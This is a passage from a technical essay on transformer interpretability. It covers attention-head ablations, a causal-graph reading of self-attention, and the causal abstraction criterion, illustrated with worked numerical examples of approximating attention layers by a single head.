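The smaller values may be mostly noise. The 0.027 is for the last head, which should have had no effect because, by the paper's numbering, it acts after the layer where the researchers compared the vectors. The paper also gives the similarity of the two intact networks as 0.34 in one place and 0.32 in another. Even with errors of this size, the first head stands out.

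This is the clearest case here of one head dominating a stack, and that head is at the start of the stack, not in the final layers. Haggi-Mani and Rish concede that the cause may simply be layer order, since the first head receives the most varied input. Like the single replacements in GPT-2, removing one head at a time doesn't show that the first head could do the job without the other five.

*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) uses the last attention layer to infer a graph of which input symbols influence which. It interprets an attention weight as the total effect of one symbol on another through all the paths in the graph, and treats everything the earlier layers compute as context for that graph.

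This division of labor resembles Johnson and Huo's use of penultimate-layer vectors, but Rohekar and colleagues state when it should work. The training sequences must come from suitable causal models, and each symbol must be identifiable from its own final vector. Training a network to fill in blanks encourages the second condition, but GPT-2's final vectors predict the next token instead, so it is doubtful that GPT-2 meets it. Different heads also give different graphs, which Rohekar and colleagues combine as a mixture instead of replacing the heads with one.

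### Causal abstraction as a standard

Two models can give the same output on every text in a test and still respond differently when someone changes them. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard that takes such changes into account. Let $\tau$ be the rule that simplifies a state of the network $N$ into a state of the small model $M$. For each intervention $i$ on the network, let $\omega(i)$ be the corresponding intervention on the small model. The small model is an acceptable abstraction, within an error $\varepsilon$, if

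$$d\big(\tau(N_i(s)),\; M_{\omega(i)}(\tau(s))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

for every starting state $s$ and every intervention in an agreed set, where $d$ measures the difference between two results. In words, intervening on the network and then simplifying must give nearly the same result as simplifying first and then intervening on the small model.

In the two-token example, one head with a weight of 0.4375 on the first token exactly replaces two layers. The replacement remains exact if we change the first token's starting vector and keep the attention patterns fixed. It fails if we make the second token attend only to itself in layer 1, which lowers its share from the first token to 0.25 in the network. The single head has no layer 1 to change, so we can only leave it alone, which gives 0.4375, or switch it off, which gives 0. The error is therefore at least 0.1875.

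The acceptable error depends on the prediction. In the tipping example, the prediction holds only if the prompt's share is above 0.209 after two copies of B and below it after three. The one-head values are 0.259 and 0.189, which leave margins of 0.05 and 0.02. An error of more than 0.02 in the share can therefore change the predicted count, even if the approximation looks good by other measures.

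For Johnson and Huo's effective head, $\tau$ averages penultimate-layer vectors to represent the conversation and the two answers. Nothing in the formula corresponds to switching off a particular head or editing a fact in a feed-forward block, so it can't meet the standard for those interventions, and Johnson and Huo don't claim that it does. A fair set of interventions would be changes to the conversation, such as adding a sentence to the prompt, because the formula predicts their effects.

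As in the earlier proposal for testing prompt changes, researchers would have to calculate the new tipping point from the old vectors before running the network on the changed prompt. In the worked example, a second copy of A raises the predicted number of B outputs from three to six. If we allow an error of one output, as Johnson and Huo do, a network with those vectors would have to produce five, six or seven B outputs.
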